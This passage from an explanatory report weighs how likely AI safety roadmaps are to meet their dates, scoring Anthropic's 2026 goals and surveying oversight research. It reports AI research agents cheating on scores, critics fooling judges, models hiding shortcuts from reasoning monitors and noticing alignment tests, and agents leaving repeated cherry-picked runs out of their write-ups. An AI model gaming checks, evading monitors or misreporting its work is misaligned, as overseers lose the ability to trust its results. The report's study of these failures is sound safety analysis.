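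OpenAI's target date of July 2027 is seven months away, so the target has not yet been missed. But the team set up to meet it lasted 10 of the planned 48 months, and no published result comes near the standard OpenAI set. The researchers can say, like the fusion planners of 1976, that they never had the resources the plan assumed.

### Anthropic's eight goals

Anthropic's goals are a better test because they are specific, the dates are close, and the company publishes what happened. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, requires it to maintain a public roadmap. The policy calls the goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals", which the company will grade openly. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it.

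The table lists every goal set in February 2026. Its sources are Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which logs each change up to 19 October, and *Previous goals*, which archives the original wording.

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Part of the follow-on work moved from 15 May to 30 September | Started by 2 April; follow-on work "broadly achieved" |
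| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | One requirement reworded in July | Retired 19 October |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | None | Met 6 October |
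| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Monitor all critical internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Data-centre and platform security added in October | Open |

Four of the eight goals had come due by December. Anthropic met three of them on time or within about a week and did not fully meet the fourth. Including the goal it met early would raise its hit rate from three in four to four in five, but the goals can't be scored fairly until all eight have come due in July 2027.

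Two of the successes were modest. The data-retention goal required only a report on how long Anthropic should keep customers' data to detect misuse, and then a decision on whether to set another goal. Anthropic finished the report three days early and decided against another dated goal. It said it was already starting a major project on the subject and that its internal processes would be enough to keep the project moving. The moonshot goal required the company only to choose some projects, begin them and set further dates.

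Those further dates were harder to keep. One project was to explore what Anthropic's main work would look like under extreme security, with networks cut off from the outside world. On 2 April the company gave itself until 15 May to list the components it would need and make a first estimate of costs and timelines. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September to free resources for the company-wide security goal. Work planned for 43 days took 181, a slip ratio of 4.2, although there had been no technical problems.

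The move may have been sensible. After early discussions, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and listed the controls it needed, but it had done little on physical security. It met the original date of 30 September for the other moonshot, a prototype for checking that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights (the numbers that make up the model).

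### A research goal met early

Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping to make weapons. In February it aimed to develop an internal method that would match or beat all the outsiders combined. It called this "a research problem" and said progress might be hard to predict, but it had a technical approach in mind.

By October it had an automated system to compare with the outsiders. The test paired each of eight questions about biological weapons with each of three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Measured from February, the slip ratio was 0.72.

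The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic also hoped the method would help it stay ahead of attackers working for governments. Beating prize competition entrants is a step towards that, but they may be much weaker than government attackers. Even so, the original goal included a fairly clear test, and the published result passes most of it by a wide margin.

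### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's description of how its models should behave and why. The alignment goal had several parts, with different outcomes.

Anthropic promised to keep the public version of the document in line with the one it uses in training, and says it has done so. In July it changed the deadline for updates, which it described as a clarification. Anthropic originally had 90 days from an internal change to update the public version, but now has 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the changed document, which can be much later.

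Anthropic also promised a process for checking a representative sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the Constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. The data may contain no other serious conflicts, but the goal covered only those that Claude could detect, so the check could not have found any that Claude can't recognize.

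The remaining parts concerned Anthropic's tests of a model's character before release. Anthropic now reports on agreement with the Constitution for every model it assesses, and recent reports include evidence from interpretability. It had also promised to "thoroughly red-team" (search for flaws in) its arguments that a model is safe, probably by testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models. It did some of this but, by its own account, less than it intended.

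Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due, and said it would spend more time thinking about which alignment goals are most effective. The result is hard to score as a simple yes or no, because most of the work got done, one part proved unhelpful, and one part fell short. It counts as a miss under the rule that a technique gets no partial credit if a safety plan depends on it.

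### Did confidence predict the results?

Anthropic stated its confidence in words for four of these goals, and gave separate levels for different parts of the alignment goal.

| Goal or part | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start security projects | High | Met |
| Data-retention report | High | Met |
| Alignment tests other than interpretability | High | Mostly met, but too little red-teaming |
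| Alignment tests using interpretability | Moderate | Met, by Anthropic's account |
| Constitution updates and training-data check | Moderate | Done, then the check stopped |
| Automated attacks on safeguards | Moderate | Met 87 days early |

The items with moderate confidence went at least as well as those with high confidence. Anthropic admitted only one shortfall, in a part it had said it was highly confident of achieving, although it had warned at the time that its red-teaming so far was not thorough enough. Six items are far too few to test anyone's judgement, particularly when three belong to the same goal. The lack of stated probabilities also makes the results harder to interpret. Three successes out of three would be mildly surprising if "moderate" means 60%, but expected if it means 85%.

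Anthropic delivered its documents on time or within days. It finished early on the goal it described as research, but the security study, which was largely planning and engineering, took four times as long as planned. Like the genome project and cheap solar power, the early success had a promising method at the start, quick trials and a numerical target. A team can't tell when it has met the alignment goal, because the goal is worded in terms such as "systematic" and "thoroughly".

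### Can a company grade itself?

Anthropic's grading has some good features. Old versions of the roadmap stay online, so anyone can compare them with the results, and the company voluntarily reported the thin red-teaming and the neglected physical security. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, and some of them would presumably notice a false claim.

Outsiders still have to take most of the evidence on trust. Nobody independent has published a check of the 24 comparisons, and "broadly achieved" is Anthropic's verdict on its own work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, objected to the policy as a whole because it asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe but lets each developer decide whether its argument is strong. He pointed out that even people who trust Anthropic to do this may not want OpenAI,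 Google or Meta to have the same freedom.

In November 2026, outside evaluators at METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That report was about risk rather than a roadmap goal, but Anthropic made both kinds of assessment under the same policy.

Anthropic seems to accept that its word isn't enough. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. If they also graded the roadmap, the scores would be much more credible.

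### Few alignment dates remain

The roadmap's alignment section no longer has a target date, only a standing promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. The closest dated goal is for monitoring internal AI development, due on 1 January 2027. Anthropic wants central records of all its critical development work, and AI that searches them for worrying conduct by employees or other AI systems. This is useful for oversight, but it would catch misbehaviour after a model had been trained rather than make the model trustworthy.

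The other open dates concern attacks, security and policy. For example, a proposal on how governments could support outside evaluators is due on 15 December 2026, and another on controlling the pace of AI development is due a month later.

Anthropic believes its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers as early as the first months of 2027. The roadmap still says the company expects to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by then. So Anthropic has a rough date for when the risky capability could arrive, but it no longer has a dated alignment goal leading up to it.

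### Using debate and criticism to help a weaker judge

Scalable oversight means supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisor. It was the first step of OpenAI's plan in 2023, and work on it has continued elsewhere. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find a subtle mistake alone will recognise it when an equally capable opponent points it out. In a simpler version, one AI proposes an answer and another criticises it.

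*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general subject. Judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. They did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead.

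That is a real gain, but judges chose between only two statements, so random guessing would have been right half the time. After hearing both sides, they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Groups that combined their opinions in a weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but this change was not statistically significant.

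AI judges benefited less consistently. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. In groups of similar AI judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The reliability of AI judges matters because developers who want to check millions of answers will need AI to do most of the judging.

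Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a reason for the mixed results. They had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming problems and visual puzzles. The control was a proposer that defended its answer with no critic to oppose it. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score gives equal weight to spotting right answers and spotting wrong ones.)

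The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges did far less checking once there was a critic. Because there were only five pairs, this explanation is no more than a reasonable guess. If it is right, developers could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing, so a single criticism may be enough.

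### What happens when a model trains against its judge

Those experiments used finished models. Using the judge's verdicts in training is a harder test, because the model can then learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Google DeepMind. They used mathematics problems because they could check the answers, but they hid the correct answers from the judge.

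In the ordinary version, a model wrote solutions and a weaker model rewarded those it judged correct. The rewards kept rising, but the solutions eventually got worse because the model had learned to persuade the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same for much longer, and the solutions did not get worse.

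| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. Accuracy also did not collapse afterwards, which may be the more useful result, because developers can't tell when quality has peaked and they should stop if nobody knows the right answers.

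Debate training worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think critics probably learn to fool the judge by default. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. A word limit addresses one known weakness, and a more capable critic might find one unknown to the researchers. On NASA's scale, this result is a good proof of concept, perhaps a little more, on problems whose answers people can look up.

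### Chains of supervisors

If people can supervise a slightly stronger AI, perhaps that AI can supervise a stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would hold. They had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or stop an opponent. They then rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the guard's score in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the guard wins with probability

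1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one time in eleven. Adding intermediate guards makes each gap smaller, but oversight then has to succeed at every step. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed together only 66% of the time.

Engels and colleagues calculated how often a chain with the best number of links would succeed against a target 400 points above the first guard in general ability. The success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the guard had to find hidden flaws in computer code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates were lower for stronger targets. For comparison, the researchers note that US regulators require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

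These were simple games played by models from early 2025, and different rules would give different figures. In debate, better judges won more often while better debaters gained little, which is what a designer of oversight would want. But the game assumed that the debaters opposed each other, and two capable systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Even the best of the four results, 51.7%, is only about even odds, and it should not be read as the chance that oversight would work in practice.

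### Automated researchers and a failed transfer

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a large improvement on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment. Researchers score success by the share of the gap recovered, where 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means that it does as well as it could have with perfect teaching. Two people spent seven days improving existing methods on a pair of small models and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

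This was a small version of the automated alignment researcher OpenAI had planned to build. The best method also worked on tasks the copies had not seen, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming.

Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its real models, and found no statistically significant improvement. The company called this an early trial of one idea with simple scoring, so the approach may still work. Still, the trial shows that a score of 0.97 on small models is weak evidence of readiness. The successful result is at about level 3 on NASA's scale, and the attempt closest to level 6, a prototype on full-scale problems, did not work.

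The copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified both. In their fuller account, they write that the main difficulty is becoming the design of good measurements, rather than having and testing ideas. Weak-to-strong training suited automation because it had a single score to raise. There is no such score for whether a model is honest, and solving that problem was the purpose of the research.

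### A technique can lose its maturity

By contrast, developers already use people or other models to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deceit, but they may not be able to keep relying on this technique. It works only when a model needs to write its thoughts down and does so honestly. The investigators of the break-in by OpenAI's agents depended on such transcripts.

Training can easily make a model's written reasoning less reliable for oversight. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, so a developer reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better. But the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2%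 to 36.4%. Because of this risk, Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, but it still did so by accident in this run.

Other developers have found similar problems without such an accident. OpenAI reported in November that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than earlier models at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning.

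The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reports a related problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence that it is aligned.

A roadmap that marked this technique as finished in 2025 would have been right at the time but misleading a year later. The slip ratio can't capture that change because it covers only the time until someone reaches the step. When a technique depends on how current models happen to work, a roadmap that calls it mature should name the model and give a date for the next test. Developers can slow the decline by not applying training pressure to the model's written reasoning, but models that think well without words will be attractive for other reasons, such as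 speed and cost.

### A government programme that asks for proof

An alternative is to require a mathematical proof, so that nobody has to rely on a judge's opinion or an AI's account of itself. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this approach through Safeguarded AI, a programme led by David Dalrymple. Experts would write a mathematical model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and specify what must never happen to it. An AI would then propose a way of running the system and a proof that this meets the specification, and a simple program that people trust would check the proof.

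Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so this could work even if the AI were far more capable than its supervisors. The weak point is the model of the world, because a proof about a grid doesn't cover a hazard that the experts left out. It is also hard to imagine a complete specification for an AI that advises millions of people.

In January 2026, Dalrymple told the Guardian that AI would be able to do a full day of research and development work by late 2026. He did not expect the science to arrive in time for people to be sure that advanced systems are reliable, and thought the next best option was to control them and limit the damage.

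## Do the lessons of chips and fusion apply to AI safety research?

Nobody yet knows how to do the hardest steps of AI safety research, and in other fields such steps were usually finished late. But safety researchers can often run an experiment in hours, they don't have to build a power plant, and AI now does some of their work. People who expect safety dates to slip as fusion's did are comparing safety research to different fields than people who expect the dates to hold, and each comparison fits some of the steps. Help from AI may not make safety techniques any less late for the systems that need them, because AI also speeds up the development of those systems.

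### The case for expecting the same delays

The planning fallacy does not depend on the technology. The Canadian students finished their theses late even though their work was only writing. Working with software doesn't help much either, since information technology projects had the most extreme cost overruns in Flyvbjerg's records. Anthropic's study of isolated networks took four times as long as planned without running into any technical problem.

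The late steps of safety roadmaps also resemble the steps that went wrong elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it needed breakthroughs, and nobody has convincingly demonstrated the top four levels of Hubinger's tree. In laser fusion, physicists extrapolated from a smaller laser and missed their deadline by a decade. Safety researchers have had similar trouble extrapolating from small models. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production* suggests that Anthropic's best weak-to-strong method may have failed on Claude Sonnet 4 because the Claude agents doing the research had fitted it to quirks of the small models they practised on.

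Sponsors reward optimism in both fields. A safety team that expected to need until 2045 would probably struggle to get computing power from a company that expects powerful AI within two years. Some dates are also meant to put pressure on staff. Anthropic describes its public goals as a "forcing function" to help departments coordinate. Coordination is a good reason to set an ambitious date, but a date set for that reason is less useful as a forecast.

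### The case for expecting something better

Fusion researchers sometimes waited a decade for their next machine, while Anthropic's automated system searched for holes in the company's safeguards in one or two days. Fast trials give researchers more chances to find a missing idea. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. This assumes that some attempt could work, which nobody can promise for the hardest steps.

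AI safety research also avoids the construction problems that delayed ITER, because a safety technique is mostly software. Once it works, a developer can copy it to every server without waiting for a factory.

Recent forecasts have also usually predicted AI progress later than it happened. If safety techniques improved the way test scores have, the dates forecast for them might be too late as well. But on the one safety question in Steinhardt's 2021 forecasts, progress was slower than forecast, and that question concerned a property that researchers could at least measure.

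Quick trials of AI safety techniques mostly happen at the proof-of-concept stage, and testing slows down as a technique nears maturity. A researcher can test an idea on a small open model in an afternoon, but a nearly mature technique has to be tested on a leading model. That takes far more computing power, and few people outside the company that owns the model are allowed to examine it.

### Safety research against the six conditions

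The table rates both fields on the conditions that might explain why earlier roadmaps were met.

| Condition | Interpretability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | No. Amodei's 2027 goal has no list of problems and no required detection rate. | Partly. Researchers have a standard score for weak-to-strong training but none for honesty. |
| Working method | No. The best tool exposed a planted motive in at most 15% of audits. | No. Adding a critic closed less than half of the gap left by a weak judge. |
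| Fast, cheap trials | Yes. Within about two months of Goodfire's findings on neurons, a follow-up had tested 23 open models. | Yes. Nine copies of Claude ran a five-day research project for about $18,000. |
| Several routes | Yes. Researchers are using probes, autoencoders, single neurons and descriptions in English. | Yes. Researchers are working on debate, chains of supervisors and mathematical proof. |
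| Steady money | Partly. Google DeepMind and Anthropic still fund teams but have moved them to nearer-term work. | Partly. OpenAI disbanded its main team after 10 of 48 months, while Britain's ARIA committed £59 million. |
| Buyers | Partly. Some of Anthropic's working monitors rely on these tools. | Partly. Developers already use models to check what other models write as they reason. |

Neither field has a working method for its hardest steps, and having one was the condition that best matched the results of the eight earlier programmes. Both fields do have fast trials. Of the eight programmes, only the genome project and solar power fully had these, and both also started with a working method. So none of the eight shows how long research takes when trials are fast but nobody has a method. Fast trials could help safety research do much better than fusion, but the comparison gives no evidence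 that they will.

Choosing a reference class for each step makes more sense than choosing one for the whole roadmap. Cheaper monitors and better automated attacks improve on something that already works, so the genome project and chip sizes, with slip ratios around 1 or below, are reasonable comparisons. Detecting deception in a model that is trying to hide it has no working method to improve on, so quantum computing and fusion breakeven, with ratios of about 2 to 4, are closer comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 goals fit this division only partly, because the network study slipped badly even though it needed no new idea.

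People who think AI will soon supply the missing ideas would reject quantum computing and fusion as comparisons even for the hardest steps in AI safety research. Whether they are right is the main point in dispute, and the answer depends on what kind of research AI can do.

### The models keep changing

Deuterium behaves the same way every year, so what physicists learned from Princeton's tokamak in 1993 is still true of a plasma under the same conditions, and later teams could build on it. Chips changed with each generation, but engineers designed the changes. Several times a year, AI developers replace the models that safety researchers study, and training gives each new model internal workings that nobody designed.

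*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of software tasks that leading models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, by the time a team finishes a safety tool that takes 18 months to develop, models will be able to do tasks 32 times as long as when the team started.

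Even a test can go out of date before its results are published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI on whether two leading models could invent a new training method. Newer models came out before the researchers finished writing it up. These had probably seen the answer in their training data, so the researchers could no longer use the same problem to test whether newer models could invent the method.

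Suppose a lie detector takes six months to test thoroughly and the developer releases a new model every four months. However good the detector is, it will never have passed its full tests on the current model. Some tools also need to be rebuilt for each new model. For example, the tool that describes internal activity in English consists of two trained copies of the model it examines, so a new model needs a new pair. A safety roadmap should therefore either include time for retesting or show that a tool can be relied on for new models without it.

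### A model may recognise the test

Unlike a fusion capsule, an AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, and several recent models often consider that they may be in a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks. About 300 realistic tests would give evaluators a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, it fails only one test in a thousand, and evaluators need about 3,000 tests for the same chance. If it recognises every test and always behaves well in them, no number of tests will reveal the harmful behaviour.

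METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was low, but was concerned that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence from alignment tests. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or use interpretability to look for signs that a model has recognised a test, though interpretability is itself immature.

The record of safety techniques is harder to score because a team can miss its goal without knowing it. The National Ignition Facility's physicists knew they had missed ignition in 2012 because they could measure the energy. A safety team could announce on schedule that a model no longer deceives anyone and be wrong, and the slip ratio would be recorded as 1 until somebody noticed the mistake.

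### How much is AI speeding up research?

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

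METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate of 1.9 is sensitive to method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and falling to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

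Outsiders can't check the conclusion fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figures also cover well-specified tasks, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Still, the result was higher than some close observers had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

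Asking researchers how much faster they work with AI is easier, but their answers are unreliable. METR (2026) warns that software developers' own estimates can be far off. In its early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. By late 2025 AI was probably saving developers time, but METR could not determine how much because many of them would no longer do the tasks without it.

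OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. The table gives the success rates from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), sorted by how long each task would take a person.

| Task length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of tasks involving complex code for running models. Researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement.

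OpenAI also has dated goals for this work. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company met that goal, which would be a slip ratio of about 1. The paper defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition is lenient, since a month later agents working alone failed at about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person a day or less. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

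Epoch AI tested whether AI can also come up with the ideas. Owen and Bye report that the researchers gave 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models had no internet access and had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was a recent method, invented by humans and unseen by either model, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

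Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and it achieved only 15% when running times were equal. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs so that chance would make their methods look better. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out of its write-up.

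A single problem is a small sample, and Owen and Bye expect progress to be fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the same conclusion with two other problems. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. So far AI seems to speed up the engineering in research much more than the search for new ideas, and the last steps of a safety roadmap need new ideas.

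### Why a general speed-up may not help

Suppose again that a safety method needs four years of work and its capability date is six years away. If AI doubles the pace of everything, the method takes two years and the capability date is three years away. This speedup doesn't change whether a method finishes on time or what slip ratio it can tolerate, but it cuts the margin in this example from two years to one.

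If AI doubles the pace of capability research but makes safety research only 1.3 times as fast, the method takes about 3.1 years to mature and misses the date by about a month. If AI had sped up neither, the method would have been two years early. Anthropic warns that automated research could outpace governance and safety measures, and that speed itself could become an important risk.

Some waiting can't be shortened by AI at all. Petronas' three years of acceptable operation would still take three years, and regulators and the public need time to decide whether to trust a technique. Researchers can also speed up only part of their own work. Suppose a safety programme would take five years, and AI makes 60% of it ten times faster. That part shrinks from three years to 0.3, the other two years stay the same, and the whole takes 2.3 years. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s*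 times faster, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster, which here is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the programme would run only 2.5 times faster.

That would be roughly enough to keep up with the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic. If AI could speed up only 30% of the work, the programme would run about 1.4 times faster and fall behind. The part that stays slow probably includes deciding what to study and whether to believe the results. Epoch AI has listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated how far AI automates each one. When OpenAI used that list to classify its agents' work, high-level planning was still a tiny share of it. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

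The formula may underestimate the gains, because researchers can change how they work. If experiments take less work, they can run many more of them and spend less time choosing which to run. Thomas Kwa of METR used a standard economic model that allows for this by multiplying output by *s* to the power *p*. Kwa's example was Anthropic's report of an eightfold increase in code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, output per researcher is multiplied by √8, or about 2.8. For the safety programme, the same model gives a multiple of about 4 instead of 2.2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and it's doubtful that extra experiments can replace judgement when the question is whether a model only looks honest.

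It is also hard to tell in advance when models will reach a given capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A safety team that needs a technique ready before models cross such a threshold could miss its deadline without knowing.

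### Is safety work easier or harder to automate?

Much of safety research is ordinary engineering. Researchers write code, train probes, run tests and look for the causes of odd behaviour. An AI that can do this work for capabilities can also do it for safety. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Some safety problems have clear measures of success. For example, an attack on a safeguard either works or fails, which helps explain why Anthropic could automate the search for attacks early.

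Safety research may also depend less on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of capability progress.

1. Computing power also drives progress, so if it grows no faster than before, software improvements have to come two to three times as fast.
2. Finding those improvements takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
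3. The easiest ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra stresses that this is very uncertain. By the same reasoning, a field that relied mostly on labour would gain more from the same help. If labour counted for 80% and computing for 20%, a tenfold increase in labour would make research about 6.3 times as fast at first, compared with 3.2 times if they counted equally. It is unclear whether safety research relies mostly on labour, since OpenAI's alignment team complained of too little computing power and tests on leading models need a lot of it.

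Safety research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because its failures are harder to notice. When a capability method fails, the model scores badly, but a model may still look safe after a safety method has failed. Epoch AI's researchers caught the inflated results because they had a human method to compare them with and checked the runs by hand. Safety research often has no such comparison, and checking everything by hand would use up much of the time saved by automation. People would also have to rely on AI agents to report honestly on whether AI can be trusted, and an agent that exaggerates its results to get a better score would be unreliable for this, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

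AI will probably speed up the early and middle steps of safety roadmaps about as much as it speeds up capability research, and perhaps more where success is easy to check. The last steps, such as showing that a capable model isn't hiding anything, are likely to speed up less, because researchers have no metric for them that an AI could work to improve.

Much also depends on how developers use the extra capacity. In August 2026, OpenAI put security restrictions on its strongest class of model. Within a week, the computing power allocated to that class fell by 59%, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's figures don't show how much of that work was on safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

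## When is it sensible to bet on the last step of a safety roadmap?

Relying on the last step of a long safety roadmap is usually a mistake, although research on that step may still be worth funding. On fairly generous assumptions, a technique planned to be ready in four years has about a 23% chance of being ready before the AI that needs it. That chance falls to 11% if the technique has only a 50% chance of ever working. Such odds can be worth taking if success would be extremely valuable, if nothing else could do the job, or if the work can be stopped at little expense. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a full understanding of AI models is worth betting on for any of these reasons.

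### Correcting a planned date

Suppose a laboratory plans to have a reliable lie detector for its leading models in four years. The first correction is to multiply the planned time by the median slip ratio of a reference class. For catching a model that hides its lies, the closest comparisons are quantum computing and fusion breakeven, which have slip ratios of about 2 to 4. Even with a ratio of 2, the lie detector would take eight years.

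A single corrected date would be too precise, so the forecaster should also give a range based on the spread of the reference class. One convenient assumption is that slip ratios are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This fits because slip ratios can't be negative and a few are very large. If the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6, about two-thirds of projects take between 0.55 and 1.8 times the median. For the lie detector, that is 4.4 to 14.6 years. The laboratory then has a 12% chance of finishing in the four years it planned, and would have to allow 13.3 years to be 80% sure of finishing.

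The figure of 0.6 is a judgement. With a median of 2, it puts 95% of slip ratios between 0.6 and 6.5, a range that covers all the programmes compared earlier. But those programmes were few, and the record of information technology projects suggests that extreme overruns may be more common than a log-normal curve implies.

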